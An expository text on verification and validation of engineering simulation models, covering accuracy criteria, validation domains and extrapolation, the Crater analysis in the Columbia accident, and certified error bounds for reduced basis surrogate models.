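ASME's *An Illustration of the Concepts of Verification and Validation* (2012) applies the V&V 10 process to a hollow, tapered beam fixed at one end. In the figures Schwer gives, the model must predict how far the beam's tip sags under load to within 10%. It predicts 14.24 mm. The single beam used for the simplest comparison sagged 14.44 mm, an error of 1.4%, but ten beams sagged 15.36 mm on average, an error of 7.3%. When the inputs are allowed to vary, the area metric is 1.19 mm, or 7.7% of that average. The model meets the requirement in all three comparisons, but testing only the one beam would have made it look far more accurate than it was.

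In an earlier version of the problem, the verdict on the model depended on the criterion. Paez, Simons and colleagues (2007), in *V&V Example Problem*, calibrated the stiffness of the support on 20 beams of uniform thickness and validated the model on 10 tapered ones, measuring the sag at four positions. At every position, the prediction was within 10% of the average measurement and within three standard deviations of it, so the model was valid by either criterion. A stricter criterion compared the distributions. It required a probability of at least 0.88, at two or more positions, that the predicted and measured sag would differ by no more than about 2.8 times the standard deviation of the measurements. The model failed this test at all four positions. Engineers have to choose the criterion before they see such results, because otherwise they can pick the one that gives the verdict they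 want.

Eça, Dowding and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of the V&V10.1 and V&V20 Modeling Error Quantification Procedures*, applied both ASME procedures to the tapered beam and found that they involve different choices and so describe the model's error differently. With Schwer's figures, $E$ under V&V 20 is 14.24 − 15.36 = −1.12 mm, with an uncertainty range around it. The minus sign means that the model predicts too little sag. The area metric, 1.19 mm, is always positive, so it does not show whether the model predicts too much or too little sag, and it has no uncertainty range of its own. Eça and colleagues also discussed how to include the experimental, input and numerical uncertainties that the ASME example had treated as negligible. They did not address whether the model was good enough to accept.

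For safety decisions, Romero prefers to compare the values that matter most, such as the 5th percentile of strength, because many different mismatches can produce the same area. But a handful of tests provides little information about the extremes. When engineers fit a normal distribution to test results and use it to estimate the range that contains the middle 95% of cases, Romero puts the chance that their range covers the true one at only about 26% with eight tests and 28% with 32. In Romero's view, neither ASME procedure had been shown to handle small samples adequately.

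### Many measurements at once

Most validation experiments produce readings at many places and times, but V&V 20 treats each one separately. ASME's *Multivariate Metric for Validation* (2024), or VVUQ 20.1, gives a method for combining them into an overall assessment. The readings may be of one quantity at several places or times, of several quantities at once, or both. The method also accounts for uncertainties that several readings share.

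When one source of uncertainty affects several measurements, judging each measurement separately can miss evidence of a model error. *Workshop on the Assessment of a Multivariate Metric for Validation*, by Eça, Lopes and colleagues, sets a test problem in which air flows over a flat plate tilted at 1°, with the tilt accurate only to 0.2°. An error in the tilt would affect readings all along the plate. Suppose it would move two of them in the same direction, by up to 3 units. If the simulation is 3 units too high at both places, a wrong tilt could explain both differences. If it is 3 too high at one place and 3 too low at the other, the tilt cannot explain both, and a model error is more likely. The two cases look equally good when each reading is judged separately. *New validation metrics for models with multiple correlated responses*, by Li, Chen and colleagues (2014), criticised existing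 methods for ignoring such connections or for giving only a yes-or-no answer.

An overall score, like an average error, can still hide a bad region among many good ones. Eça, Lopes and colleagues asked participants to calculate the metric for separate groups of points in the smooth flow, the turbulent flow and the transition between them, which makes a local failure easier to find.

### From component tests to the whole system

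Engineers usually validate a complicated model in stages, from single components through subsystems to the complete system. Paez and colleagues describe such a *validation hierarchy* for an aircraft wing. Its stages are, in order, a uniform beam, a tapered beam, a real wing with the load at one point, the same wing with the load spread out, and a wing with its non-structural parts attached. According to Schwer, the customer sets the accuracy required at the top level, and the validation team works out what to require at the lower levels.

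Tests at the lower levels help to show whether the model gives the right answer for the right reason. Suppose a wing tip bends 100 mm, of which 60 mm comes from the wing's panels and 40 mm from its joints, and the model predicts 50 mm from each. A test of the whole wing would show no error. Separate tests of the panels and joints would show that the model underestimates the panels' bending by 17% and overestimates the joints' by 25%. If a new design doubles the joints' contribution, the real wing will bend 140 mm and the model will predict 150 mm.

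Measuring more than one quantity in the same test serves a similar purpose. Schwer compared predictions with measurements for both the strain on the beam's surface and the sag at its tip. For the single beam that made the model look accurate, the predicted strain was off by 7.0%, five times the error in the sag. This was a sign that the close agreement at the tip was partly luck.

Component tests cannot replace tests of the whole system, because some effects, such as slipping between parts, appear only when the parts are assembled. But tests become more expensive towards the top of the hierarchy. Jakeman and colleagues describe the same pattern for models in general, with the least data available for the conditions in which people will use the model. Their glacier model, for example, is meant to predict how much ice will be lost by 2100, which nobody can measure yet.

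## The validation domain and the risk of extrapolation

An experiment shows how accurate a model is under the conditions tested. Engineers nearly always want to use the model under other conditions too, and the experiment's value then depends on how different those conditions are.

### Validation and intended-use domains

Suppose a model predicts the stress in a bracket from two inputs, the load and the temperature. Each experiment is a point on a chart with one axis for each input. ASME calls these points *validation points*, and together they form the *validation domain*. The *intended-use domain* is the region of the chart where engineers will rely on the model.

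Suppose the tests covered loads of 0 to 20 kN and temperatures of 0 to 60 °C. If the bracket will carry 5 to 15 kN in a heated building, the intended-use domain lies inside the validation domain, and every prediction is an interpolation between tests. If the bracket will hang outdoors through winters of −30 °C, the domains overlap only partly, and the cold-weather predictions are extrapolations. If it will hold a furnace door at 400 °C, the domains do not overlap.

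When tests cover only part of a model's intended use, engineers can run more tests, restrict the model to that part, or extrapolate. In *A comprehensive framework for verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification in scientific computing*, Roy and Oberkampf (2011) hold that engineers who extrapolate can only estimate how uncertain the prediction is, and cannot assess the model's accuracy, because they have no data to assess it against.

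The chart may also lack an axis for a variable that matters, such as corrosion. If every tested bracket was new, a corroded one lies outside the validation domain at any load and temperature. A validation domain applies to only one quantity of interest.

Jakeman and colleagues recommend that modellers specify four domains at the outset. The *verification domain* covers conditions simple enough for modellers to check the solution. The *calibration domain* covers the data used to adjust the model, the validation domain covers the data used to check it, and the *application domain* is the same as the intended-use domain. For their glacier model, the domains range from idealised ice sheets to the conditions of 2100, with increasingly complicated processes.

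A surrogate also has a training domain, the range of conditions covered by the simulation runs used to build it. A prediction is well supported only if it lies inside both the training domain and the validation domain. Widening the training domain only requires running more simulations, so a surrogate may interpolate between runs under conditions where nobody has validated the simulation.

### Checking whether a case lies inside the domain

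The simplest check is whether each input lies between the lowest and highest values tested, but this can pass combinations that were never tested. If all the hot tests on the bracket used light loads and heavy loads were applied only in cold tests, a hot, heavily loaded bracket would pass even though no test resembles it.

Good coverage also becomes harder to achieve as the number of inputs grows. Suppose the tests cover 90% of the intended range of each input. With two inputs, they cover at most 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the intended-use domain. With ten inputs they cover at most 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, and with fifty at most 0.5%. An engineer who sees "90% covered" beside each of ten inputs could easily miss that about two-thirds of the domain lies outside the tested range of at least one input.

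A stricter check uses the *convex hull*, the shape that a rubber band would take if stretched around the validation points. A new case $z$ lies inside the hull if it is a weighted average of the tested cases $x_1, \dots, x_n$:

$$z = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i = 1$$

*Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) explains that a computer can treat this as a standard optimisation problem, and that if no suitable weights exist, the case lies outside. The hot, heavily loaded bracket fails this check. *Predicting Critical Heat Flux with Uncertainty Quantification and Domain Generalization* (2024) applies the check to data on when boiling water stops cooling a hot surface effectively, an important limit for reactor fuel. Of 2,458 test points, 2,307 lay inside the hull of the training data and 151 (about 6%) outside, so the researchers could examine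 accuracy on those 151 separately.

The convex hull of the test points includes the gaps between them. If engineers have tested an aircraft model only at half and twice the speed of sound, the hull still includes the speed of sound itself, where shock waves change the flow and the model may be least accurate.

With many inputs, the hull may also fill almost none of the domain. Suppose engineers run one test at the centre of the intended-use domain, then move each input in turn to its lowest and highest value while keeping the others at the centre. These tests cover the full range of every input. With two inputs, the hull is a diamond that fills half the domain. With three it fills a sixth, and with ten, the hull of the 21 tests fills one part in 3.6 million. Filling the whole domain would require a test at every corner, which means 1,024 tests for ten inputs. When inputs outnumber tests,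 the hull has no volume. For example, two tests of a model with three inputs form only a line.

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) argues from such results that new samples of high-dimensional data almost never fall inside the hull. Predictions for these samples can still be good, so the hull is useless for telling good predictions from bad ones. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) suggests that the hull may be too strict for data with a hundred or more inputs and describes an enlarged version.

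The distance to the tested cases can still be informative. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) reports that test photographs lay outside the hull of the training photographs, but much closer to it than in the same comparison with scrambled images. But combining different inputs into one distance requires a common scale. Whether 5 kN beyond the tests is further out than 20 °C beyond them depends on how strongly each input affects the model's error.

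A sensitivity analysis, which varies the inputs and measures how the output changes, can help set the scale. Choudhary, Voyles and colleagues (2016), in *Probability Bounds Analysis Applied to the Sandia Verification and Validation Challenge Problem*, studied a fictional company's storage tanks. In their model, the maximum stress depended mainly on the thickness and radius of the wall and not at all on the metal's stiffness, so a distance measure for predicting stress could ignore stiffness. But they warn that a sensitivity analysis of an unvalidated model can mislead, because it shows only which inputs matter in the model.

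Surrogates that calculate their own uncertainty still need these checks. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) compares several ways of calculating it on a simple curve-fitting problem. Within the training range, the uncertainty intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. When the test also included points beyond that range, none of the methods was fully reliable, because the predictions there depended mostly on modelling assumptions.

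### Estimating the error outside the domain

Roy and Oberkampf estimate a model's error outside the validation domain by extrapolating the trend in the error inside it. Their example is a wind tunnel in which air cools as it expands and must stay above 80 K to avoid condensing. The tunnel will run at a supply pressure of 20 MPa, but the experiments, whose data they made up for the illustration, only go up to 12 MPa.

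1. They calculate the area metric, the measure of disagreement between predictions and experiments, at each tested pressure. It is 3.10 K at 7 MPa, 2.89 K at 10 MPa and 2.80 K at 12 MPa.
2. They fit a straight line to these values, $\hat{d} = 3.518 - 0.0608x$, where $x$ is the pressure. At 20 MPa the line gives 2.30 K.
3. They calculate a 95% prediction interval, the range that should contain the result of a new comparison at 20 MPa if the line is right. It is 2.30 ± 0.97 K, and it widens with distance from the middle of the tests.
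4. They take the upper end, 3.27 K, and widen the predicted range of temperatures by that much in both directions.

The basic simulation predicts 85.3 K, so this allowance takes up more than half of the 5.3 K margin above the 80 K limit, before any allowance for numerical error or variation in the air supply.

The method assumes that the error continues to follow the fitted trend. Here the trend is downward, so the line alone would predict a smaller error at 20 MPa than any of those measured. The interval compensates, but its width depends on how far the points scatter around the line, so three points exactly on a line would give an interval of zero width at any pressure. Even at 40 MPa, more than three times the highest tested pressure, the same calculation gives only 3.7 K.

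The physics may also change. In the experiments, the thin layer of slow air along the tunnel wall is smooth, but at 20 MPa it may be turbulent. Roy and Oberkampf allow for this separately by running the simulation with a range of effective tunnel widths, which they could do only because they knew the flow might change.

Their method also needs measurements of the quantity of interest, which Choudhary and colleagues did not have. They had to judge whether the stress in a fleet of 450 tanks might exceed the metal's strength, but the experiments had measured only how far the tank walls moved. They found where each measured movement fell in the model's predicted distribution, and used the stress at the same position in the stress distribution in place of a measurement. This gave a probability of failure as high as 0.0034, above the limit of 0.001, and they judged the tanks unsafe.

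This substitution works only if errors in predicted movement resemble errors in predicted stress. The team found that the metal's stiffness strongly affects the movement but not the maximum stress. A wrong stiffness value could therefore make correct stress predictions look wrong.

Another approach, from Kennedy and O'Hagan, adds a correction to the model and learns it from the data, together with the model's adjustable numbers $\theta$:

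$$\text{measurement} = \text{model}(x, \theta) + \delta(x) + \text{noise}$$

The correction $\delta(x)$, called the *model discrepancy*, is a Gaussian process. Near the tests, it follows the observed errors. Far from them, in the usual version, its mean returns to zero and its uncertainty levels off at a fixed value. The approach therefore assumes that errors far outside the domain have the same typical size as errors inside it.

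Different combinations of the correction and the adjustable numbers may also fit the data equally well. The beam in the calibration example sagged 10 mm at 1 kN and 24 mm at 2 kN, and the model predicted a sag of $\theta$ times the load. With $\theta = 10$ and corrections of 0 and 4 mm, the model fits both tests exactly. It also fits with $\theta = 12$ and corrections of −2 and 0 mm. If the correction has faded to zero at 5 kN, the first version predicts 50 mm and the second 60 mm.

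Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan showed the problem in 2014 with a similarly simple model. Including a discrepancy term gave correct predictions within the range of the data, but they recovered the true value of the adjustable number only when they also supplied realistic prior knowledge about the discrepancy. That knowledge has to come from understanding the physics. Jakeman and colleagues likewise report progress in estimating extrapolation error for models that combine reliable physical equations with a less reliable component, but much less for models learned entirely from data.

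### Scaling from test rigs to full plants

Nuclear engineers cannot stage a serious accident in a full-size power plant, so they test small rigs and use *scaling analysis* to argue that the results carry over. The idea is to describe the conditions by ratios that do not depend on size. For flow in a pipe, the most important is the Reynolds number:

$$Re = \frac{\rho V L}{\mu}$$

Here $\rho$ is the fluid's density, $V$ its speed, $L$ the pipe's diameter and $\mu$ the fluid's viscosity. If no other ratio matters, flows in pipes of the same shape with the same Reynolds number behave alike. Tests of fast water in a narrow pipe can then stand in for tests of slow water in a wide one. The wide pipe's Reynolds number may be within the tested range even if its diameter is far outside it.

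Usually several ratios matter, and a small rig cannot match them all. A one-tenth-scale aircraft model in ordinary air needs ten times the full-size aircraft's speed to match its Reynolds number, so a test of flight at 70 m/s would have to run at 700 m/s. That is about twice the speed of sound, where the flow is quite different.

A reactor rig might keep a pipe's full height but have only a hundredth of its cross-section. Its diameter is then a tenth of the original, and each litre of water touches ten times as much wall, so the wall heats or cools the water far more than in the plant. Engineers call this a *scaling distortion*, and must either show that it is harmless or correct for it. When they apply the rig's results to the plant, they also assume that they have identified every important process and that no new one appears at full size. For example, water in a wide vessel can circulate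 in patterns that a narrow pipe does not allow.

### Crater and the loss of Columbia

On 16 January 2003, a large piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and struck its left wing. Engineers had to judge, while the crew was in orbit, whether the damage would let hot gas into the wing on re-entry. For the tiles that protected the wing's underside they used Crater, a formula that predicts how deeply debris penetrates a tile. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gives it as:

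$$p = \frac{0.0195\,(L/d)^{0.45}\,d\,\rho_P^{0.27}\,(V - V^*)^{2/3}}{S_T^{1/4}\,\rho_T^{1/6}}$$

Here $p$ is the depth, $L$, $d$ and $\rho_P$ are the foam's length, diameter and density, and $S_T$ and $\rho_T$ are the tile's strength and density. $V$ is the foam's speed perpendicular to the tile's surface, and $V^*$ is the speed needed to break the tile's coating. Engineers wrote the original equation in 1966 for tiny meteoroids and later adapted it to tiles. The constant 0.0195 comes from experiments and must have units of its own for the two sides to balance. The formula therefore lacks the kind of scaling argument that could justify using it for much larger pieces.

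The board compared the conditions of the Columbia analysis with the limits of Crater's tests:

| Parameter | Tested or validated range | Columbia analysis | In range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | Up to 3 cubic inches | 1,200 cubic inches | No |
| Diameter, $d$ | 0.4–2.0 inches | 6 inches | No |
| Length divided by diameter, $L/d$ | 1–20 | 3.3 | Yes |
| Foam density | 1–3 pounds per cubic foot | 2.4 pounds per cubic foot | Yes |
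| Speed | Up to 810 feet per second | About 700 feet per second | Yes |
| Tile material | Standard tile | Standard and denser tile | Partly |

The foam had 400 times the volume of the largest test piece. Its ratio of length to diameter was within the tested range only because both dimensions were far larger than in the tests. The engineers knew this. In their slides of 23 January, *Orbiter Assessment of STS-107 ET Bipod Insulation Ramp Impact*, Parker, Chao and colleagues (2003) put the volume even higher, at 1,920 cubic inches, and described the flight condition as "significantly outside of test database".

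They also had to extrapolate the coating threshold $V^*$. In the tests, it fell from 542 feet per second for the smallest pieces to 208 for 3-cubic-inch pieces. For the Columbia foam they used 33, which roughly continues that trend. The choice mattered because doubling the threshold in one case reduced the predicted depth from 3.37 to 2.49 inches, and the tiles they examined were about 2 to 3 inches thick.

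At one location, Crater predicted damage 4.7 inches deep in a tile at most 2.8 inches thick. The engineers discounted this prediction because Crater had overpredicted damage in tests with small pieces, which led them to consider it conservative, and because it did not allow for the stronger, denser layer at the bottom of each tile. The board found that the engineers had no theoretical or experimental validation for assuming that the foam would stop at that layer, and Crater's safety margin had been established only for small pieces.

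The slides contained a reason to doubt that Crater's predictions were conservative. On a flight in 1992, a piece of foam of similar size had apparently made a gouge half an inch deep, and Crater predicted 0.53 inches for the estimated conditions of that impact. This was weak evidence, since an impact angle only two degrees steeper would have tripled the prediction, but it was the slides' only comparison with foam of this size.

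The wing's front edge was made of a different material, reinforced carbon-carbon, and the engineers had no foam impact tests for it. They used a similar formula based on tests with small pieces of ice. Parker and colleagues report that it predicted a depth of 0.23 inches, about the full thickness of a panel, at an impact angle of 15 degrees, and 0.28 inches at 20 degrees. One possible debris path struck the edge at 21 degrees. The engineers reasoned that foam is softer than ice and concluded that an impact at 21 degrees was not a problem.

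Columbia broke up on re-entry on 1 February, killing its crew of seven. Investigators later fired foam at a panel from the front edge of a wing, and the foam made a hole about 16 inches across.

Tests on tiles had the opposite result. In the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Impact Modeling* (2003), Walker describes five shots at a tiled landing-gear door, at angles of 5 to 13 degrees, that caused at most small gouges at the tiles' edges. Walker explains this result using the measured strength of foam and tile. Foam striking straight on begins to crush a tile at about 224 feet per second, however large the piece, provided it is wide enough to press fully on the tile. The thinnest test pieces needed higher speeds to do damage, probably because they buckled first.

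This suggests that the downward trend in $V^*$ should have levelled off near 200 feet per second instead of continuing to 33. The comparison is rough, because Crater's threshold is for breaking the coating and Walker's is for crushing the tile. Walker also calculated that a spinning piece could do more damage than the tests showed.

The engineers discounted two alarming predictions for similar reasons. They were apparently right about the tiles and wrong about the front edge of the wing, but they had no tests that could distinguish the two cases. Photographs of the wing in orbit might have helped, and the board counted three requests for them during the flight, but NASA never obtained any. On 24 January, managers heard at a meeting that the foam strike was not a safety issue, with little discussion of the assumptions behind the analysis.

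## Guaranteed error bounds for reduced-order models

Crater gave a depth of damage but no estimate of how wrong that depth might be for such a large piece of foam. Engineers can sometimes bound one source of error, the gap between a surrogate and its full-order model. If they know the equations that the full-order model solves, they can compute a bound for each new case without running the full-order model on it. The best-developed way to do this is the *reduced basis method*.

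### How the reduced basis method works

A full-order model of a structure usually comes down to a large system of linear equations, $A(\mu)\,u = f$. Here $u$ lists the unknowns, such as the displacement at every mesh point, $f$ lists the loads, and the matrix $A$ describes the stiffness. The parameter $\mu$ is something the engineer wants to vary, such as a thickness. The method has three steps:

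1. Solve the full-order model at a few values of $\mu$. Each solution is a *snapshot*.
2. Approximate the solution at any other $\mu$ by a weighted sum of the snapshots.
3. Choose the weights so that the residual, which is what remains when the approximation is put into the equations, is perpendicular to every snapshot. This step, called *Galerkin projection*, turns a million equations into as many equations as there are snapshots.

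Suppose two separate springs each carry a force of 1. The first has stiffness 1 and the second has stiffness $\mu$, so

$$A(\mu) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & \mu \end{pmatrix}, \qquad f = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad u = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1/\mu \end{pmatrix}$$

An engineer solves this at $\mu = 1$ and gets the snapshot $(1, 1)$. A reduced-order model built from only this snapshot can represent only solutions in which both springs stretch by the same amount $c$. The residual is $(1 - c,\; 1 - \mu c)$, and it is perpendicular to $(1, 1)$ when its entries sum to zero, which gives $c = 2/(1+\mu)$.

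At $\mu = 0.5$, the model predicts that both springs stretch by 1.333, but the true stretches are 1 and 2. The error is the vector $(-0.333, 0.667)$, which has length 0.745. At $\mu = 0.1$, the model predicts 1.818 for both, the true stretches are 1 and 10, and the error has length 8.22.

### The bound

With a million unknowns, the engineer does not have the true solution to compare with, but can still compute the residual. In the example, it is the force on each spring that the predicted stretch fails to balance. Write $\hat{u}$ for the approximation, $e = u - \hat{u}$ for its error and $r = f - A\hat{u}$ for the residual. Since $Au = f$,

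$$Ae = Au - A\hat{u} = f - A\hat{u} = r$$

Taking the dot product of both sides with $e$ gives $e \cdot Ae = e \cdot r$. The right-hand side is at most $|e|\,|r|$, because a dot product never exceeds the product of the two lengths. For the left-hand side, define the stability constant (here also called the *coercivity constant*) as the smallest value that $v \cdot Av / |v|^2$ takes for any vector $v$, and call it $\alpha$. The left-hand side is then at least $\alpha |e|^2$. If $\alpha$ is positive, dividing by $\alpha|e|$ gives

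$$|e| \le \frac{|r|}{\alpha} \le \frac{|r|}{\alpha_{LB}}$$

where $\alpha_{LB}$ is any positive number known not to exceed $\alpha$. In the example, $\alpha$ is the stiffness of the softer spring. A given unbalanced force can hide a larger error in a soft structure than in a stiff one.

| $\mu$ | Residual | Stability constant | Bound | True error | Effectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.471 | 0.5 | 0.943 | 0.745 | 1.27 |
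| 0.1 | 1.157 | 0.1 | 11.57 | 8.22 | 1.41 |
| 0.01 | 1.386 | 0.01 | 138.6 | 98.0 | 1.41 |

The last column is the *effectivity*, the bound divided by the true error. At $\mu = 0.1$, the predicted solution $(1.818, 1.818)$ has length 2.57 and the bound is 11.57, so the engineer can tell without knowing the true answer that the prediction is useless. The residual alone is a much weaker warning, because it only triples between the first row and the last while the error grows 130-fold.

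The guarantee depends on $\alpha_{LB}$ being a lower bound. If the engineer kept using $\alpha_{LB} = 0.5$ at $\mu = 0.1$, the supposed bound would be 2.31, less than a third of the true error.

### Offline and online stages

The method saves time only if the work for each new $\mu$ does not depend on the size of the full-order model. Engineers therefore do the large computations beforehand, in an *offline stage*, and leave only small ones for the *online stage*. This requires a matrix that splits into a sum of fixed matrices with simple coefficients, such as $A(\mu) = A_1 + \mu A_2$. Devaud and Rozza (2017), in *Certified Reduced Basis Method for Affinely Parametric Isogeometric Analysis NURBS Approximation*, call this splitting one of the crucial assumptions of the method.

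In the spring example, projecting each piece onto the snapshot offline leaves the online equation $(1 + \mu)\,c = 2$. The length of the residual also comes from a few stored numbers:

$$|r|^2 = 2 - 2c\,(1+\mu) + c^2(1+\mu^2)$$

With twenty snapshots, the online stage solves twenty equations, whether the mesh has a thousand points or a million.

When the approximation is good, the formula for $|r|^2$ subtracts nearly equal numbers, so a computer that carries about 16 digits cannot reliably resolve a residual smaller than about $10^{-8}$ of the load. *Reduced Basis method for finite volume simulations of parabolic PDEs* (Boyaval, Enchéry and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by rewriting the residual in terms of perpendicular vectors, a technique from *A numerically stable a posteriori error estimator for reduced basis approximations* (2014).

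Boyaval and colleagues model the pressure in rock around a store of carbon dioxide. Their matrix does not split exactly, so they approximate it with a sum of six terms, accurate to about one part in $10^{14}$. Strictly, the bound then applies to the approximated equations rather than the original ones. The difference hardly matters at that accuracy, but it would with a cruder approximation.

### Choosing the snapshots

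The *greedy algorithm* uses the bound to decide where to run the full-order model. The engineer lists many candidate values of $\mu$, called the training set, and starts with one snapshot. The computer evaluates the bound at every candidate, runs the full-order model where the bound is largest, adds the result to the snapshots and repeats until the largest bound is small enough. The algorithm can examine thousands of candidates while running the full-order model only a few dozen times.

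Suppose the candidate values of $\mu$ are 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2. With the snapshot from $\mu = 1$, the bounds are 11.57, 0.943, 0 and 0.471, so the algorithm solves the full equations at 0.1, where the bound is largest, and adds the snapshot $(1, 10)$. Every possible pair of stretches is a weighted sum of $(1, 1)$ and $(1, 10)$, so the reduced-order model is now exact for every $\mu$.

Reaching the tolerance guarantees accuracy only at the candidates. The model may be less accurate for a new case between them, but the engineer computes the error bound for that case online and will notice. O'Connor (2016) points out in *Bounding Stability Constants for Affinely Parameter-Dependent Operators* that nobody can improve the model at that stage, so this may be too late for a model that has to respond in real time.

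The training set also grows quickly with the number of parameters. With ten values for each of six parameters, it has a million candidates. Jiang, Chen and Narayan (2017), in *Offline-Enhanced Reduced Basis Method through adaptive construction of the Surrogate Parameter Domain*, reduce the computation by searching a much smaller subset, which they rebuild as the snapshots accumulate. They acknowledge that it is fairly easy to construct cases in which the subset misrepresents the full set, though this didn't happen in any of their test problems.

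### Bounding the stability constant

Calculating $\alpha$ exactly for a new $\mu$ means solving an eigenvalue problem as large as the full-order model. The *successive constraint method*, which *Basic Ideas and Tools for Projection-Based Model Reduction* (2019) dates to 2007, finds a lower bound much more cheaply. For the springs,

$$\frac{v \cdot A(\mu)v}{|v|^2} = y_1 + \mu y_2, \qquad y_1 = \frac{v_1^2}{|v|^2}, \quad y_2 = \frac{v_2^2}{|v|^2}$$

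and $\alpha(\mu)$ is the smallest value of this sum over all the pairs $(y_1, y_2)$ that some vector $v$ can produce. The method searches a larger but simpler set of pairs. Because this set includes all the real ones, the minimum can only come out too low, which is the safe direction.

1. Find the range of each $y$. Here both lie between 0 and 1. This alone would allow the pair $(0, 0)$ and give a lower bound of zero, which is useless.
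2. Calculate $\alpha$ exactly at a few values of $\mu$. At $\mu = 1$ it is 1, so every real pair satisfies $y_1 + y_2 \ge 1$.
3. For a new $\mu$, minimise $y_1 + \mu y_2$ subject to these constraints. This is a small linear programming problem, which a computer solves quickly.

At $\mu = 0.1$, the minimum is at $(0, 1)$ and the lower bound is 0.1, which is the true value. The lower bound depends on where the engineer did the exact calculation. If the engineer had done it at $\mu = 0.5$, the constraint would have been $y_1 + 0.5y_2 \ge 0.5$, and the lower bound at $\mu = 2$ would have been 0.5 instead of the true value of 1. The error bound there would still be valid, but twice as large as necessary.

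Each exact calculation also gives an upper bound on $\alpha$ at other parameter values, and the method runs the next calculation where the gap between the upper and lower bounds is widest. Boyaval and colleagues selected 25 parameter values this way, after which the gap was at most 0.0018% of the upper bound. In *A Certified Natural-Norm Successive Constraint Method for Parametric Inf-Sup Lower Bounds*, Chen (2015) explains that a faster variant without an upper bound often gave extremely pessimistic results. Chen's version adds an upper bound, and its lower bounds can be orders of magnitude more accurate.

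Sometimes the method fails to produce a positive lower bound on $\alpha$. Huynh, Pichi and Rozza (2018), in *Reduced basis approximation and a posteriori error estimation*, note that engineers can then use the upper bound instead. The error formula looks the same, but it now gives an estimate rather than a guaranteed bound.

The method also handles only one parameter value at a time. O'Connor covers whole regions in advance. Because $\alpha$ is a concave function of the coefficients in the split matrix, a straight line between two known values never lies above it. For the springs, $\alpha$ is 0.5 at $\mu = 0.5$ and 1 at $\mu = 2$. The line between them gives 0.67 at $\mu = 1$, which is below the true value of 1. The offline work can require a great deal of computation when there are many parameters.

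### Results on engineering problems

Huynh and colleagues applied the method to a plate with a crack in the middle, pulled from both ends. The parameters were the crack's length and the plate's height, and the full-order model had 6,422 unknowns. They bounded the error in the plate's energy. For this output, the bound is the squared residual divided by the stability constant. Across 200 random test cases, the largest bound on the relative error was 2.7% with 5 snapshots, 0.095% with 10 and 0.0006% with 20.

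Engineers studying a crack mainly want the stress intensity factor, which helps them predict how the crack will spread. Huynh and colleagues calculated it from the difference in energy between two cracks whose lengths differed by 0.001. Dividing by that small difference in length magnifies the error bound, so 15 snapshots gave wide error bars, and the researchers needed about 30 to narrow them.

The table compares this problem with three others from the same work. The effectivities are averages over the test cases.

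| Problem | Unknowns | Snapshots | Full-order time | Reduced-order time | Effectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cracked plate | 6,422 | 40 | 14 s | 0.050 s | 7.5 |
| Plate of nine blocks | 8,112 | 40 | 8.1 s | 0.033 s | 11 |
| Thick curved beam | 5,426 | 10 | 9 s | 0.115 s | 41 |
| Two-layer vessel | 7,423 | 40 | 8.2 s | 0.167 s | 60 |

The reduced-order models were between 49 and 280 times faster, including the time to compute the bound. The bounds are looser for the beam and the vessel because their output is a displacement that is not directly tied to the load, and the bound has to combine two residuals.

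These full-order models are small, and the times leave out the offline stage. Boyaval and colleagues also report the offline work for their three-dimensional, time-dependent model, which has 15,210 cells. With a basis of 95 vectors, the reduced-order model ran 155 times faster than the full model. Splitting the matrix and bounding the stability constant took as much time as 12 full simulations, and in their first test the greedy algorithm ran another full simulation at each of its 32 steps. An engineer would therefore need more than 44 runs before the method saved any time. That is still far fewer than the 4,000 simulations used for Huang and Stuart's neural surrogate, although that surrogate models airflow around a car, which is a much harder problem.

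Their standard bound on the pressure had an effectivity between about 20 and 100, and a new bound reduced this to between 4 and 20. Boyaval and colleagues warn that a loose bound in certification can force engineers to use an unnecessarily large basis. How much this matters depends on how fast the error falls. In the cracked plate, going from 5 to 10 snapshots made the bound 29 times smaller, so only a few extra snapshots make up for an effectivity of 8.

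### Where the bounds loosen or fail

These bounds do not include the full-order model's own error, which can be far larger. For the curved beam, the largest relative error bound with 10 snapshots was 0.000002%. When Huynh and colleagues compared the full-order model with a standard engineering formula for such beams, the two differed by up to 2.9%, over a million times as much. The formula is also approximate, so the difference does not show which was wrong.

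The engineer also needs the equations in a usable form to compute the residual. Commercial simulation software often returns a solution without giving access to its matrices. *Non-Intrusive Least-Squares Reduced Basis Methods* (2026) combines snapshots from a black-box solver with residual certificates. This removes the need for access to the solver's internals, but someone still has to write down the equations.

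The bound can be loose even when the stability constant is exact. Zhang (2018), in *Primal-Dual Reduced Basis Methods for Convex Minimization Variational Problems*, points out that the effectivity can be as large as the ratio of the largest stiffness to the smallest, or the square root of that ratio, depending on what is measured. For the springs at $\mu = 0.1$, the ratio is 10, but the effectivity is only 1.41. Measuring the error by its energy would remove the problem, but the corresponding measure of the residual changes with $\mu$, so the quick online calculation no longer works. A common compromise is to use the energy at one fixed $\mu$.

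Resonance makes this ratio extreme. Suppose two springs of stiffness 1 and 4 each carry a mass of 1 and vibrate at frequency $\omega$. The matrix now has diagonal entries $1 - \omega^2$ and $4 - \omega^2$, and the first changes sign at the resonance $\omega = 1$. For such problems, Chen gives a bound that replaces $\alpha$ with the *inf-sup constant*, which for these springs is the smaller absolute value of the two entries. At $\omega = 0.99$ the entries are 0.0199 and 3.0199, so a residual of 0.01 gives a bound of 0.50. If the residual is all on the first spring, the error is also 0.50. If it is all on the second, the error is 0.0033 and the bound is about 150 times too large, because the bound uses only the residual's size and must cover the worse case.

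*Data-driven reduced-order models for the radiative transfer equation* (2026) includes a similar calculation for radiation passing through a material that scatters and absorbs it. The stability constant follows directly from $\kappa$, the largest fraction of the radiation's interactions that are scattering, without solving an eigenvalue problem. The true error lies between $|r|/(1+\kappa)$ and $|r|/(1-\kappa)$, so the upper bound can be up to 3 times the true error when $\kappa = 0.5$ and up to 199 times when $\kappa = 0.99$.

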